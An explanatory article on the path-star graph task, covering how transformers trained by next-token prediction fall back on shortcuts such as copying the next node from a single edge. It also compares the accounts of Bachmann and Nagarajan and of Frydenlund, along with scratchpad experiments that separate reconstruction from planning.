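# Shortcut solutions in transformer graph reconstruction tasks and how to detect them

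## The task of rebuilding a path from a shuffled list of edges

Graph reconstruction tasks are small synthetic problems that researchers use to study what a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, learns from its training data. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, some of which are joined by links, called edges. The model receives the edges one at a time in random order and has to work out which distant nodes are connected, for instance by writing down the path from one node to another. Transformers can get most of the output right by following simpler rules that happen to produce the same tokens. Much of the research concerns how to recognise those rules and how to get a model to learn the real procedure.

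The best-known version comes from Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. They wanted the easiest problem that still forces a model to look ahead, so that any failure would be remarkable. Models trained in the ordinary way did no better than guessing at the one step that requires lookahead. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) and *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) have since applied the task to diffusion language models, which can fill in an answer in an order other than left to right.

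### The path-star graph

A path-star graph has a start node from which D separate paths of equal length lead outward. Each path is an arm. M is the number of nodes in an arm, counting the start node, so the whole graph has D(M−1)+1 nodes and D(M−1) edges. The first node of an arm after the start is its leading node, and the last is its target node. Here is a graph with D=3 and M=4, which will serve as the example throughout:

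```
7 - 4 - 9 - 2
7 - 1 - 8 - 5
7 - 6 - 3 - 10
```

The graph has ten nodes and nine edges. The start node is 7, the leading nodes are 4, 1 and 6, and the target nodes are 2, 5 and 10.

Two nodes are adjacent when an edge joins them, so 7 is adjacent to 1 but not to 5. The degree of a node is the number of edges that meet at it. The start node has degree three (D in general), each target node has degree one, and every other node has degree two. Each edge is written as its two nodes, so a node's degree equals the number of times its number appears in the edge list. Both properties can be read directly from the list. Anyone can find the target nodes by looking for numbers that appear once, without following any arm.

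The model never receives the drawing. Its input is the edge list in shuffled order, for example:

```
6 3,  8 5,  7 4,  9 2,  7 1,  3 10,  4 9,  1 8,  7 6
```

In each pair, the node nearer the start comes first. The list comes with a query containing the start node and one target node, here 7 and 5. The required answer is the arm that joins them, 7 1 8 5.

Papers order this input differently. Bachmann and Nagarajan put the query after the edges, while Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, puts it first. In Frydenlund's format, the example takes 32 tokens: four for the query and its opening and closing marks, 27 for the nine edges with a separator after each, and one to announce the answer. Shuffling the edges matters more than any of these choices. If the data generator kept each arm's edges together and in order, the leading node would always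 be a fixed distance before its target node, and a model could find it by counting back.

The node numbers are random too. For each new graph the program draws them without replacement from a fixed pool, so 7 may be the start node in one graph and sit in the middle of an arm in the next. The edge between 1 and 8 exists in this graph only. Frydenlund calls such nodes "semanticless" because nothing about the number 8 helps in finding its neighbours, whereas the word "Paris" might help in finding "France". *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) uses a related task, naming the node a given number of edges from a start, and likewise notes that the model receives the graph with the input rather than storing it as a fixed set of facts.

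Memorising is hopeless at any realistic size. With a pool V of node numbers, Frydenlund counts

|V|! / (|V| − D(M−1) − 1)! × D

ways to draw the numbers in order and then choose a target. For a graph of the example's shape and a pool of 100 numbers, that comes to about 1.9 × 10²⁰, before counting the 9! orders in which the edges can appear. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained on 200,000 samples. A model that succeeds on new graphs must therefore have picked up some general procedure, though the procedure may not be the one the designers had in mind.

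### How the model reads the list and writes the answer

Most of these experiments use a decoder-only transformer, which reads a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, here node numbers and punctuation marks. At every position, it scores each vocabulary entry as the possible next token, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A stack of attention layers lets each position collect information from other positions, but a causal mask blocks information from later ones.

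The probability that the model assigns to a whole answer is a product, with one factor per token:

p(7 1 8 5 | prompt) = p(7 | prompt) × p(1 | prompt, 7) × p(8 | prompt, 7 1) × p(5 | prompt, 7 1 8)

Training raises these factors for the correct answers. The model is not trained to predict the prompt, because the prompt's random numbers are unpredictable. In teacher forcing, the standard method, the model receives the correct earlier tokens rather than its own predictions. For example, when it learns to predict 8, it receives the correct earlier token, 1, even if at that stage of training it would have written 4.

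In free generation, the model chooses a token, adds it to the sequence and continues from there, errors included, so small error rates can compound. With a 1% chance of error at each step, a 200-token answer has a probability of about 0.87 of containing at least one mistake. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that critics of language models who raise this familiar problem assume that training has produced an accurate next-token predictor. Their task is meant to show that it sometimes does not. Researchers can also test a trained model by giving it the correct earlier tokens at each step, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of test produced it. Frydenlund's 2025 tables include both.

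Some experiments add a scratchpad, an intermediate sequence that the model learns to write before its answer. Each token in the scratchpad becomes input for later tokens, so the model doesn't have to do all the work internally. The scratchpad also gives the model more targets to train on. How much it helps depends heavily on what it contains. In the example, it might hold the arm in reverse, 5 8 1 7, before the answer 7 1 8 5. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) studies a similar setup on general directed graphs, in which the prompt lists the edges and names a target and a root, and the model writes a trace of nodes starting from the root.

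### Working backward from the target

The solution that the designers intended starts at the end of the arm. For target node 5 it takes three lookups in the shuffled list:

1. Find the pair with 5 in second place. It is 8 5, so 8 comes before 5.
2. Find the pair with 8 in second place. It is 1 8, so 1 comes before 8.
3. Find the pair with 1 in second place. It is 7 1, and 7 is the start node, so 1 is the leading node.

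The answer is the same chain in reverse. Each backward step is determined, because every node except the start has exactly one edge leading into it. Going forward takes more work because three edges leave node 7 and nothing there shows which one leads to 5, so one has to follow arms until one of them reaches 5. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) describes a third method, which traces every final node back to its leading node and then selects the pair that matches the query. This method also depends on tracing an arm from one end to the other.

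Finding the leading node generally takes M−2 lookups, and confirming that it is adjacent to the start takes one more. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) analyses a graph with two arms of three nodes, where a single lookup gives the leading node. Bachmann and Nagarajan had noted that a model can easily learn the backward solution at that size. With four nodes per arm, as in the example, the model has to chain two lookups, and the result of the first does not appear in the query.

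A transformer without a scratchpad has to complete that chain inside its layers before it writes the second token of the answer. It can do one lookup per layer, but then the number of layers it needs is proportional to M. It needs fewer layers if it joins edges into segments of two, then joins those into segments of four, and so on. Frydenlund (2024) proved that a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of M is enough in theory, so lack of capacity does not by itself explain why a model fails on arms this short.

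The causal mask adds a difficulty that a person with the list on paper would not have. In the shuffled list above, 8 5 is the second pair and 1 8 is the eighth. The network cannot access 1 8 while it processes 8 5, so it can join the two only at the later position, by attending back to 8 5. The order is reversed for 7 1 and 1 8, where the pair nearer the start of the path comes first in the list. Frydenlund observes that a decoder-only model must learn a separate rule for each order, and the example's arm requires both.

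### Why only the leading node requires reconstruction

Under teacher forcing, the model can copy the first of the answer's four tokens, 7, from the query, where it is always in the same place. When predicting the third, it is given the correct second token, 1, and only one edge in the list starts at 1, namely 1 8. It can find the fourth token from 8 in the same way or copy it from the query. For the second token, the model is given 7, but three edges start at 7, and only the connection to 5 through node 8 determines which edge is correct.

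A model that cannot make this connection can still identify the leading nodes by adjacency and pick one at random, which succeeds one time in D. Under teacher forcing, its average token accuracy may still be high. It is 83% in the example, where three tokens are certain and one is guessed, and about 97% when D=2 and M=15. Studies of the task therefore report accuracy on the leading node separately, or count an answer as correct only when the whole arm is correct.

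### Pairings and yes/no answers

Writing out one arm is the standard output, but two others matter for what follows.

In the first, the model pairs every leading node with its target node. For the example, the output is 1 5, 4 2, 6 10, ordered by leading node. Frydenlund used such pairings as a scratchpad in 2025 and deliberately left out the nodes in between, because a model that wrote out the full arms could follow single edges from node to node and would never have to connect distant ones. Since the pairing covers all arms, the model doesn't have to choose the right one and only has to reconstruct the graph. The task therefore helps show whether a model struggles with planning or with reconstruction itself.

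The other output is a yes or no answer to whether any path joins two nodes. In a path-star graph the answer is always yes, because all arms meet at the start node. Removing node 7 from the example leaves three separate chains, so 1 and 5 are connected but 1 and 10 are not. Answering correctly then requires much the same knowledge as the pairing does. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) trains models on this question using random graphs, in which each possible edge is present with a fixed probability. The input is a table with a row and a column for every node and a 1 wherever two nodes are adjacent, and the model outputs answers for all pairs of nodes at once. The model has no causal mask and generates no sequence, so teacher forcing is not involved and any shortcut the model learns must have another cause.

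### What counts as a shortcut

A shortcut is a rule that gives correct outputs on the training data without the computation that the task was meant to require. Because this definition depends on intention, the intended solution has to be stated before anyone can say that a model has avoided it. For example, when each arm's edges are listed together and in order, counting back a fixed number of positions is a shortcut that always gives the right answer, but it stops working once the edges are shuffled.

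Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish this ordinary kind of shortcut from one that teacher forcing makes possible. An ordinary shortcut links the prompt to the answer, and it usually shows up when the test data differ from the training data. Under teacher forcing, a model can also link earlier parts of the answer to later ones, as when it finds 8 from the 1 before it. This edge lookup, known in the literature as the Clever Hans cheat, is a valid way to get from 1 to 8. But it accounts for nearly all of the training signal without helping the model predict the leading node, so the model can fail on new graphs of exactly the kind it trained on.

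### Why the experiments use small models

Most of the evidence comes from small transformers trained from scratch only on these graphs. Frydenlund's 2025 models have eight layers, two attention heads and 64-dimensional embeddings, with roughly 400,000 weights in the layers. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer with twelve layers and 384 dimensions. In one of the few exceptions, they also fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer language model pretrained on ordinary text.

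Researchers train models from scratch mainly to control what the models learn from. A commercial model's training text may have included path-finding problems with worked solutions, in which case its success or failure would reveal little about how the skill arises. With their own training data, researchers know every regularity the model could learn. Experiments usually also keep D and M the same in training and testing, so unfamiliar graph sizes can't explain a failure.

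The experiments also need to be small enough to repeat, because the outcome depends on chance. Identical set-ups with different random seeds can end in complete success or complete failure, so a single run proves little. In 2025, Frydenlund repeated most experiments five times, for a total of 1,220 runs, each of which took at most about a day on one modest graphics card. Nobody could train a large language model that many times. These controlled experiments support a narrower conclusion, however. Bachmann and Nagarajan state that they did not demonstrate the failure in very large models, and that a model whose earlier training included step-by-step path-finding might well solve the task.

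## Copying the next node from a single edge

Edge lookup lets a model write everything after the leading node without working out which target the arm leads to. For the third token of the example's answer, 7 1 8 5, the model receives the correct second token, 1, finds the only pair that begins with 1, which is 1 8, and predicts 8. Edge lookup does not use the target in the query, so it would still produce 8 if the query named 10 instead of 5 and the model still received 1 as the second token.

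This procedure is easy for a transformer to learn. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that something like an induction head could carry it out. An induction head is an attention mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token after it. Here it would have to skip the pair 7 1, where only a separator follows the 1, and copy the 8 from the pair 1 8.

The shortcut is named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The horse was reacting to involuntary cues from its trainer, and its answers were wrong when he was absent. In the path-star task, the cue is the correct earlier token. The model isn't given this token in free generation, so it has to continue from whichever leading node it picked.

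### Copying the start and target from the query

A model can also copy the start and target nodes from the query. Copying the target works because every graph in an experiment has the same arm length M, so the target always appears at the same position in the answer. In Frydenlund's 2025 experiments, models learned the start and target nodes immediately, which Frydenlund attributes to these positional shortcuts. Training on arms of several lengths would prevent the target shortcut, since the target's position would then vary.

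When the earlier tokens are correct, edge lookup and positional copying both give 5 as the last token, so accuracy can't show which one the model uses. Their predictions differ once the model has started down the wrong arm. After 7 4 9, edge lookup gives 2, whereas copying gives 5, even though no edge joins 9 and 5.

If a model uses these shortcuts and guesses the leading node, its expected token accuracy under teacher forcing is

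(M − 1 + 1/D) / M

In the example, the token accuracy is (3 + 1/3)/4, the 83% given earlier, but only 33% of whole answers are correct. Longer arms raise the token accuracy but not the share of correct answers. In free generation, the token accuracy of a model that follows edges to the end would fall to 50% in the example, because the model gets all four tokens right one time in three and only the start node right otherwise.

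### The original experiment

Besides their small transformer and GPT-2 Large, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained Mamba, a recurrent architecture that doesn't use attention. They drew training and test graphs from the same distribution, with node numbers between 0 and 99. They trained each model until it fitted the training data, for up to 500 passes in the cases that took less compute, to rule out a late jump in performance.

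They then had the models generate answers for new graphs. In a second test, they supplied a randomly chosen leading node and checked whether the model followed that node's arm to its end, regardless of the query. The ranges below cover the three models.

| D | M | Chance (1/D) | Whole answer correct | Followed the supplied arm to its end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 48.5–49.8% | 97.6–99.8% |
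| 2 | 20 | 50% | 48.7–49.2% | 98.3–100% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 19.1–20.2% | 99.5–100% |
| 10 | 5 | 10% | 8.1–10.3% | 95.9–99.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 5% | 0–3.5% | 0% |

Except on the largest graphs, where the models had trouble fitting even the training data, their accuracy was about what picking an arm at random would give. The second test shows that they had learned to follow whichever arm the leading node was on. Given a query for 5 and the leading node 4, such a model continues with 9 2. The test also indicates that these models did not copy the last token from the query. With ten arms, a random leading node belongs to the wrong arm nine times out of ten, so a model that copied the target would usually have failed.

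The models had reached perfect accuracy on their training examples, including the leading nodes. Since they were at chance on new graphs, they must have memorised the leading nodes they had seen. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that training on more data would still favour edge lookup, because the lookup fits any number of examples equally well.

Accumulating errors can't explain the result either. When given the correct leading node, the small transformer completed the rest of the arm almost without error, even with paths of length 40. Nearly all of the failure happens at the second token.

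Bachmann and Nagarajan concluded that training by next-token prediction causes the failure, since Mamba failed in the same way as the transformers and the models did badly even on the distribution they had trained on. They expect similar trouble wherever an author has to decide a later part of a text before writing an earlier one. Their example is a story with a conflict, then a backstory, then a resolution that draws on both. A model could learn to write the resolution from the preceding text without learning to plan the conflict with that resolution in mind. This is conjecture, as they ran no experiment on stories, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text generation.

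### Replication with fresh graphs

Later experiments have reproduced the failure at the leading node. In 2024, Frydenlund trained a six-layer transformer on two million samples, reshuffling the edges on every pass through the data. With M fixed at 5, the model did not learn the task in any of the 11 runs at each D from 2 to 5.

Frydenlund's 2025 replication ruled out several other possible explanations. A program generated 100 million new graphs during each training run, so the model had no fixed set of examples to memorise. The pool of node numbers was only as large as the graph, with nine numbers for the smallest graphs. The query came before the edges, so the model could use the target while processing them. The network's eight layers were enough to trace arms of five or seven nodes one lookup at a time.

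None of the 40 runs, five random seeds for each of eight graph sizes, succeeded. On whole answers, no run beat chance by even ten percentage points, with either teacher forcing or free generation. Accuracy on the leading node was 50% for D=2, 33% for D=3, 25% for D=4 and 20% for D=5. In 39 of the runs, accuracy on the next two nodes was 100%. These accuracies were measured during training, but every graph was new, so memorising couldn't have raised them.

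In the remaining run, with D=5 and M=7, the model failed to learn even edge lookup. It scored 4% on the leading node and on each of the next two. A graph of that size has 31 nodes, 25 of which lie between the start and the targets, and guessing among those 25 gives exactly 4%. The model may have learned which nodes can appear in the middle of an answer but not how to choose between them.

Poorly chosen training settings could explain the failure, but settings are hard to tune on this task because they all give chance performance. Frydenlund therefore chose the settings on an easier edge order that models could learn, then reran the baseline with them. No model learned the task within 100 million samples, which makes a simple tuning error less likely but doesn't prove that the task is impossible to learn.

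### How excess information uses up the training signal

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that edge lookup leaves the model without the examples it could have used to learn to trace an arm. To predict 8 from only the query and the edge list, without first receiving 1, the model would need one backward lookup, from 5 to 8. Predicting the leading node takes two, from 5 to 8 and from 8 to 1. Learning to predict the later tokens this way could therefore help the model learn the harder prediction, but under teacher forcing it gets them right without tracing the arm.

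Each token adds −log p to the loss, the quantity that training reduces, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Once the model has learned the shortcuts, p is close to 1 for three of the example's four tokens, and they add almost nothing. The leading node adds log 3, about 1.10, because the model divides its probability equally among three candidates. From then on, only the loss on this token can train the model towards reconstruction.

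The leading node is hard to learn even when edge lookup is no help. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the leading node, so that edge lookup was never useful. Accuracy stayed at chance, with 50.2% for two arms and 18.9% for five when M was 5. Frydenlund got the same result in 2024, with no success in 11 runs at each of four values of D. Edge lookup therefore does its damage by leaving the model with only the leading node to learn from, and not through a direct effect such as moving the weights somewhere they can't recover from.

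Frydenlund (2025) calls this "supervision adulteration" and attributes it to too much information during training. The shortcut depends on the combination of three things: the tokens the model has to predict, the correct earlier tokens it receives, and the edge list in the prompt. For the third token of the example, the model has to predict 8, receives 1, and can find 1 8 in the prompt, so it can look up the answer instead of reconstructing it. If the edge 1 8 were missing from the prompt, or if the model didn't receive the 1, the lookup would be impossible. Frydenlund sees the same problem in an attempt to teach a model to count by having it predict the next number in a consecutive sequence, since the model can learn which number follows which without counting.

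The two accounts agree on the mechanism but disagree about what it implies for next-token prediction. Frydenlund considers the broader claim unfounded, "or at least extremely limited", because small transformers do learn the task with ordinary next-token training after modest changes to the data, some of which leave edge lookup fully available. On this view, the failure comes from how the task combines its information, and the problem should matter much less in natural language, where the previous word seldom determines the next. The successes are evidence against treating the original failure as a general limit of next-token prediction, but they are confined to small graphs, so they don't establish that it is a good way to learn graph search.

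### Why one token may be too little

Neither account so far explains why a model can't learn to trace an arm from the leading node alone, even after training on millions of examples with the correct answer.

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the model has to search blindly for a way to trace the arm. They treat tracing as a chain of l routines, each chosen from a set C of candidates. One candidate might return the token just before a node in the edge list, another the token several places earlier. If only one candidate is right at each step, only one of the |C|^l possible chains is correct. With ten candidates, there are 100 possible chains for the example's two lookups and 10¹³ for the thirteen lookups that an arm of 15 nodes requires. A chain with a single wrong routine usually ends at the wrong node, so the loss doesn't show that the other routines are right.

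The argument's weak point, which they acknowledge, is that every step of this task uses the same routine, so a model biased toward repeating one routine would have to search only |C| possibilities. An ordinary transformer has separate weights in each layer, so it can repeat a routine but doesn't have to. They present the argument as conceptual and do not formally prove that it describes real training.

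Frydenlund's conjecture concerns sensitivity, which measures how many separate parts of an input can each change the output when altered. In the example, replacing the 5 in the query with a 2 changes the answer from 7 1 8 5 to 7 4 9 2, although the other 31 tokens of the prompt stay the same. The extreme case is parity, which is whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Flipping any digit flips the answer, and transformers are known to have great difficulty learning it. Frydenlund cites a construction by Hu and colleagues that expresses parity as a path-star task in which the model outputs only the leading node. A model that could find the leading node in every path-star graph could therefore compute parity, so finding the leading node must be at least as hard as computing parity.

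However, that argument concerns the hardest graphs, so we can't infer from it how hard it is to learn from random graphs. Dependence on one token also can't be enough to make a token hard to learn. The last token of the answer depends entirely on the target in the query, and models learn it immediately because they only have to copy it. If sensitivity makes learning harder, it must do so in combination with the tracing.

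The experimental support is also thin. Frydenlund reasoned that naming several nodes of the arm in the query during training would make the answer less dependent on any one of them. This helped on small graphs. But naming a single node, chosen at random from the arm, worked better overall, even though the answer still depends on one token. With two arms of seven nodes, for example, all five runs succeeded with a single node, but only three of five did with several. Frydenlund concludes that something other than reduced dependence on single tokens explains the improvement, but leaves the conjecture open because the varying queries also add noise that could have hidden an effect.

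### Looking back a fixed distance

If tracing an arm through scattered edges is what makes the task hard, keeping the edges of each arm together should make it easier. Frydenlund tried this in 2024 by shuffling whole arms and leaving the edges within each arm in order. The example then becomes, for instance:

```
7 6,  6 3,  3 10,  7 1,  1 8,  8 5,  7 4,  4 9,  9 2
```

All 11 runs succeeded at every D from 2 to 5 when the query came before the edges. When it came after them, all runs still succeeded with two arms, but only 36% did with three and 9% with four or five. The query's position matters because the causal mask lets the model use only earlier tokens. If the query comes first, the model can already identify 5 as the target when it processes the edge 8 5. When Frydenlund shuffled individual edges again and kept the query first, no run succeeded.

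The models could have gotten perfect scores without learning to reconstruct arms, because this order lets a model count back from the target instead, as Frydenlund pointed out in 2025. It has to go back M−1 edges, starting with the target's own. In the example, these are 8 5, then 1 8, then 7 1, and the answer is the second node of 7 1. The model doesn't have to match the 8s in the first two edges or the 1s in the second and third, so it would give the same answer if the middle edge contained two unrelated numbers.

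The 2025 experiments removed the fixed distance but kept the order within each arm by mixing the edges of different arms while still listing each arm's edges from the start outward. All runs succeeded on graphs with up to four arms of five nodes, but none succeeded with four arms of seven. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from the order in which the causal mask lets a model see the edges. The perfect scores from shuffling whole arms can't show how much, because a model could have gotten them by counting.

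## Finding the ends of paths without connecting them

Edge lookup works only when each output token is adjacent to the one before it. That is never the case in Frydenlund's (2025) graph reconstruction scratchpads, which are lists of leading-target pairs that models write before answering.

Nearly all of the models failed, but they learned a good deal about what the lists should look like. They found the leading and target nodes and put one of the two sets in numerical order, but they didn't learn which leading node belongs to which target node.

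### Four ways to list the pairs

The pairs need a fixed order. Otherwise the example's three pairs could appear in six orders, all equally correct, and the model would have no way of knowing which one to reproduce. Frydenlund sorted them by number, using either the leading nodes or the target nodes, and put either the leading node or the target node first in each pair. For the example, that gives four scratchpads:

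| First in each pair | Sorted by | Scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| Leading node | Leading node | 1 5 4 2 6 10 |
| Target node | Leading node | 5 1 2 4 10 6 |
| Leading node | Target node | 4 2 1 5 6 10 |
| Target node | Target node | 2 4 5 1 10 6 |

The usual answer, 7 1 8 5, follows the scratchpad. The scratchpad would be the same if the query named 2 or 10 instead of 5.

When the sorted node comes first in a pair, the model has already written one end of the arm before it predicts the other. In 1 5 4 2 6 10, after writing 1, the model can reach 5 by going forward through the edges 1 8 and 8 5. In 2 4 5 1 10 6, after writing 2, it can reach 4 by going backward through 9 2 and 4 9. In the two mixed formats, the sorted node comes second, so the model has to predict the other end first. For example, the scratchpad 5 1 2 4 10 6 begins with 5 because 5 is on the same arm as 1, the lowest leading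 node, and the model has to work that out before it has written the 1.

All runs with these scratchpads used five-node arms. Each arm has two nodes between its ends, so connecting the ends takes three lookups, one more than in the example.

### How adjacency and degree reveal the ends

The leading nodes are the ones adjacent to the start node, which the query names. In the example's edge list, three pairs begin with the start node 7 (7 4, 7 1 and 7 6), so the leading nodes are 4, 1 and 6. A model can collect all three at once by attending to the tokens that come right after a 7, without having to combine one edge with another.

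The target nodes have degree one, so a model can find them by picking the numbers that appear only once in the list, here 2, 5 and 10. The causal mask doesn't interfere with the counting, because the scratchpad comes after the whole list.

Frydenlund attributes the models' success with target nodes to this kind of counting. However, the evidence is the accuracy of the models' output, and another rule would produce the same output on every path-star graph. Each edge is written with the node nearer the start first, so a model could also find the target nodes by picking the numbers that never come first in a pair.

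The model can sort either set without any information about the paths. Once it has found 4, 1 and 6, it writes them in increasing order, as 1, 4, 6. It only has to learn the order of the numbers, which is the same in every graph, whereas the edges change each time. In these experiments, the pool of node numbers was also no larger than the graph, so every number appeared in every training example. Frydenlund notes that sorting gives the otherwise meaningless node numbers a kind of meaning, since it relates them to each other independently of the edges.

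These rules contain no information about which leading node is paired with which target node. If the 5 and the 2 were swapped in the edge list, the arm starting at 1 would end at 2 and the arm starting at 4 would end at 5, but the leading nodes, the target nodes and their numerical orders would stay the same. Because the graphs are random, every possible pairing is equally likely given only the two sets.

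Models also learn the adjacency rule when there is no scratchpad. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained small transformers to output only the leading node of the correct arm. The models typically first learned to name any neighbour of the start node, which brought their accuracy up to chance. They then either learned to find the right neighbour or memorised the training graphs. The first stage generally took longer on graphs with more arms, and with ten arms the models never completed it. The graph reconstruction scratchpads had at most five pairs, so it is unclear whether models would still find the path ends in graphs with many more arms.

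### What the models learned

Frydenlund trained models on all four formats with two, three, four and five arms, using five random seeds for each combination, for 80 runs in total. A run counted as successful if the model got more than 95% of whole answers right in free generation. Four of the 20 runs with two arms succeeded, and none of the 60 runs with more arms did. Two of the successful runs used the format 1 5 4 2 6 10, and the two formats that put the target node first had one each.

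Frydenlund's results table gives the best combination a success rate of 40%, meaning that two of the five models learned the task. This could be misread as a typical model solving 40% of the graphs.

For the graphs with four arms, Frydenlund also plotted the accuracy of each scratchpad token during training, given the correct earlier tokens. In all four formats, the models learned to predict the sorted nodes correctly. Accuracy on their partners was 1/4 for the first pair, 1/3 for the second, 1/2 for the third and 1 for the last.

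Guessing without repetition produces this pattern. Suppose the leading nodes are sorted and come first. The model writes the lowest one and guesses among four target nodes. The test then supplies the correct target node, whatever the model guessed, and the model can rule it out for the next pair. By the fourth pair only one target node is left, so the perfect accuracy at the end of the scratchpad comes from elimination and requires no tracing.

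The models did no better when they could start from the sorted end of each arm. There is only one edge to follow at each step, whether going forward from a leading node or backward from a target node. The models failed in both directions, so the failure can't be due to having to trace arms backward, as the standard task requires.

In all 80 runs, including the 76 failures, the model got more than 95% of final answers right when given the correct scratchpad. In the example, it can find 5 in the scratchpad, copy its partner, 1, and complete the arm by looking up edges. In free generation, it has to rely on the pairing it wrote itself. If that pairing is random, the target node in the query is matched with its true partner one time in D, and accuracy is the same as it would be without a scratchpad. None of the 76 failed runs exceeded that accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

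### How successful a guess can look

A model could sort one set perfectly and match the other set to it at random, without using any node twice. In the example, it might write the scratchpad 1 10 4 2 6 5. Every number is the end of an arm, leading nodes and target nodes alternate, and the leading nodes are in the right order. Four of the six tokens are correct, but 5 is paired with 6, so the model would begin its answer with 7 6 and go down the wrong arm.

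With the correct earlier tokens supplied, such a model gets all D sorted nodes right, plus an average of 1/D + 1/(D−1) + … + 1 of their partners. Its expected accuracy on the 2D scratchpad tokens is therefore

(D + 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/D) / 2D

For three arms, this is (3 + 1.83)/6, or about 81%. Accuracy is lower in free generation because a wrong guess uses up a node that belongs in another pair. A random matching has one correct pair on average, whatever the number of arms, so the expected accuracy is (D + 1)/(2D). The chance of getting every pair right is 1/D!, because there are D! possible matchings.

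| D | Scratchpad tokens correct, earlier tokens supplied | Scratchpad tokens correct, free generation | All pairs correct | Leading node in the answer correct, free generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 75% | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| 3 | 81% | 67% | 1 in 6 | 1 in 3 |
| 4 | 76% | 63% | 1 in 24 | 1 in 4 |
| 5 | 73% | 60% | 1 in 120 | 1 in 5 |

These values are calculated for an ideal guesser, but the accuracies that Frydenlund plotted for four arms match the guesser's token by token. Averaging over both the scratchpad and the answer would give a higher accuracy. With four arms of five nodes, the average would be 85% if the guesser were given the correct earlier tokens, because it would get all five answer tokens right.

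The scratchpad leaves more training signal for learning the pairing than the standard task does. In the standard task, once the model has learned the shortcuts, only the leading node remains uncertain, and it adds log D to the loss. In the scratchpad, the partners add log D + log(D−1) + … + log 2 = log D!. For four arms, the loss rises from 1.39 to 3.18 and comes from three tokens instead of one. The models could therefore have reduced their loss by more than twice as much by learning to connect the ends of the arms, but they still didn't learn to do so.

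This suggests that the number of tokens that require reconstruction isn't what matters most. Frydenlund's explanation is that the scratchpad lacks subtask decomposition (training signals that reward shorter versions of the full reconstruction). All the arms have the same length, so the model needs three lookups for every partner it can't find by elimination. A model that had learned to chain only two lookups would reach a node in the middle of the arm, and no token in the scratchpad would reward it for getting that far.

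### Whether this is a planning problem

Bachmann and Nagarajan presented the path-star task as a minimal test of planning. Frydenlund concludes from the scratchpads that planning isn't what makes it hard. When the model has written 1 and has to write 5, it fails even though it only has to follow edges from a node it already has, with one way to go at each step and no choice between arms. Frydenlund asks whether a problem that involves no choices is a planning problem.

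The results with the correct scratchpad strengthen the argument that choosing the right arm isn't the main difficulty. The models had no trouble choosing it once they were given the pairing of the ends, but they couldn't reconstruct the paths even when there was no arm to choose.

*Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* takes a different view, and its experiments are a useful comparison. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* locates the difficulty in the choice of arm at the start node, which a model avoids by working backward from the target. The experiments compare ordinary left-to-right transformers with diffusion models on three variants of the task:

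- When the models wrote the arm in reverse, both kinds could learn the task one edge at a time.
- When they received the start node and the leading node as a hint, the rest of the arm again took only single-edge steps.
- When they had to predict only the leading node, both kinds had to connect the whole arm in one prediction, and the diffusion models lost their advantage.

In each variant, the two kinds of model needed similar amounts of training data. But the variants can't show whether the difficulty comes from choosing an arm or from chaining several lookups, because the first two remove both and the third keeps both. The pairings are better evidence on this question because they remove the choice but keep the chain.

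Xu and colleagues found similar evidence when they fine-tuned large language models to name the leading node and then tested them on longer arms than they had trained on. Most of the wrong answers were nodes on the correct arm. A model that works backward from the target but stops too early would produce this pattern. Such a model never compares arms, since every node it can reach from the target is on the correct one.

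Part of the disagreement is about what counts as planning. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* treats the path-star graph as one of the simplest planning tasks, but says the model must combine information from several segments of a path to determine which nodes are reachable, which is close to what Frydenlund calls reconstruction. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes both the simpler backward method and a forward search that backtracks from wrong arms. Only the forward search involves trying alternatives, so whether the task requires planning depends on which solution one considers.

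Frydenlund's conclusion is most convincing as a claim about this task. A path-star graph requires only one decision, and the correct choice follows immediately from the pairing. When planning a trip with several stops, an early choice can restrict later ones, but the scratchpad experiments involve no such dependence. Frydenlund therefore argues against using the path-star task to evaluate methods meant to improve planning. The difficulty could still matter for such methods, since planning often requires chaining several steps, as Frydenlund acknowledges.

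### Arm length, model size and number of runs

All 80 runs used arms of five nodes, which may be just past the length at which small models begin to fail. Xu and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer with 1.6 million weights to find the leading node. It succeeded for most of the arm counts they tried when each arm had four nodes, but never when each had five. More layers, more attention heads or larger internal representations did not overcome the limit. Frydenlund's runs do not show whether models would learn the pairings on graphs like the example, where each connection takes only two lookups. If they did, the difficulty would lie in chaining more than two lookups rather than in reconstruction itself.

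Larger pretrained models get somewhat further. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, both did better than chance on arms of up to six nodes. GPT-5.4, a commercial model from early 2026, did so on arms of up to eight, with only a few examples in the prompt and its written reasoning turned off. The test was lenient, since a model only had to beat chance reliably for one number of arms and name a single leading node, not all the pairs. The results suggest that scale and pretraining raise the limit only slightly.

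They also found that models trained directly on arms of seven, eight or nine nodes stayed at chance, while models trained on arms of six nodes beat chance on all three of those lengths. A failed run therefore shows that training didn't lead the model to a procedure for connecting the ends, not that the network would be unable to carry one out.

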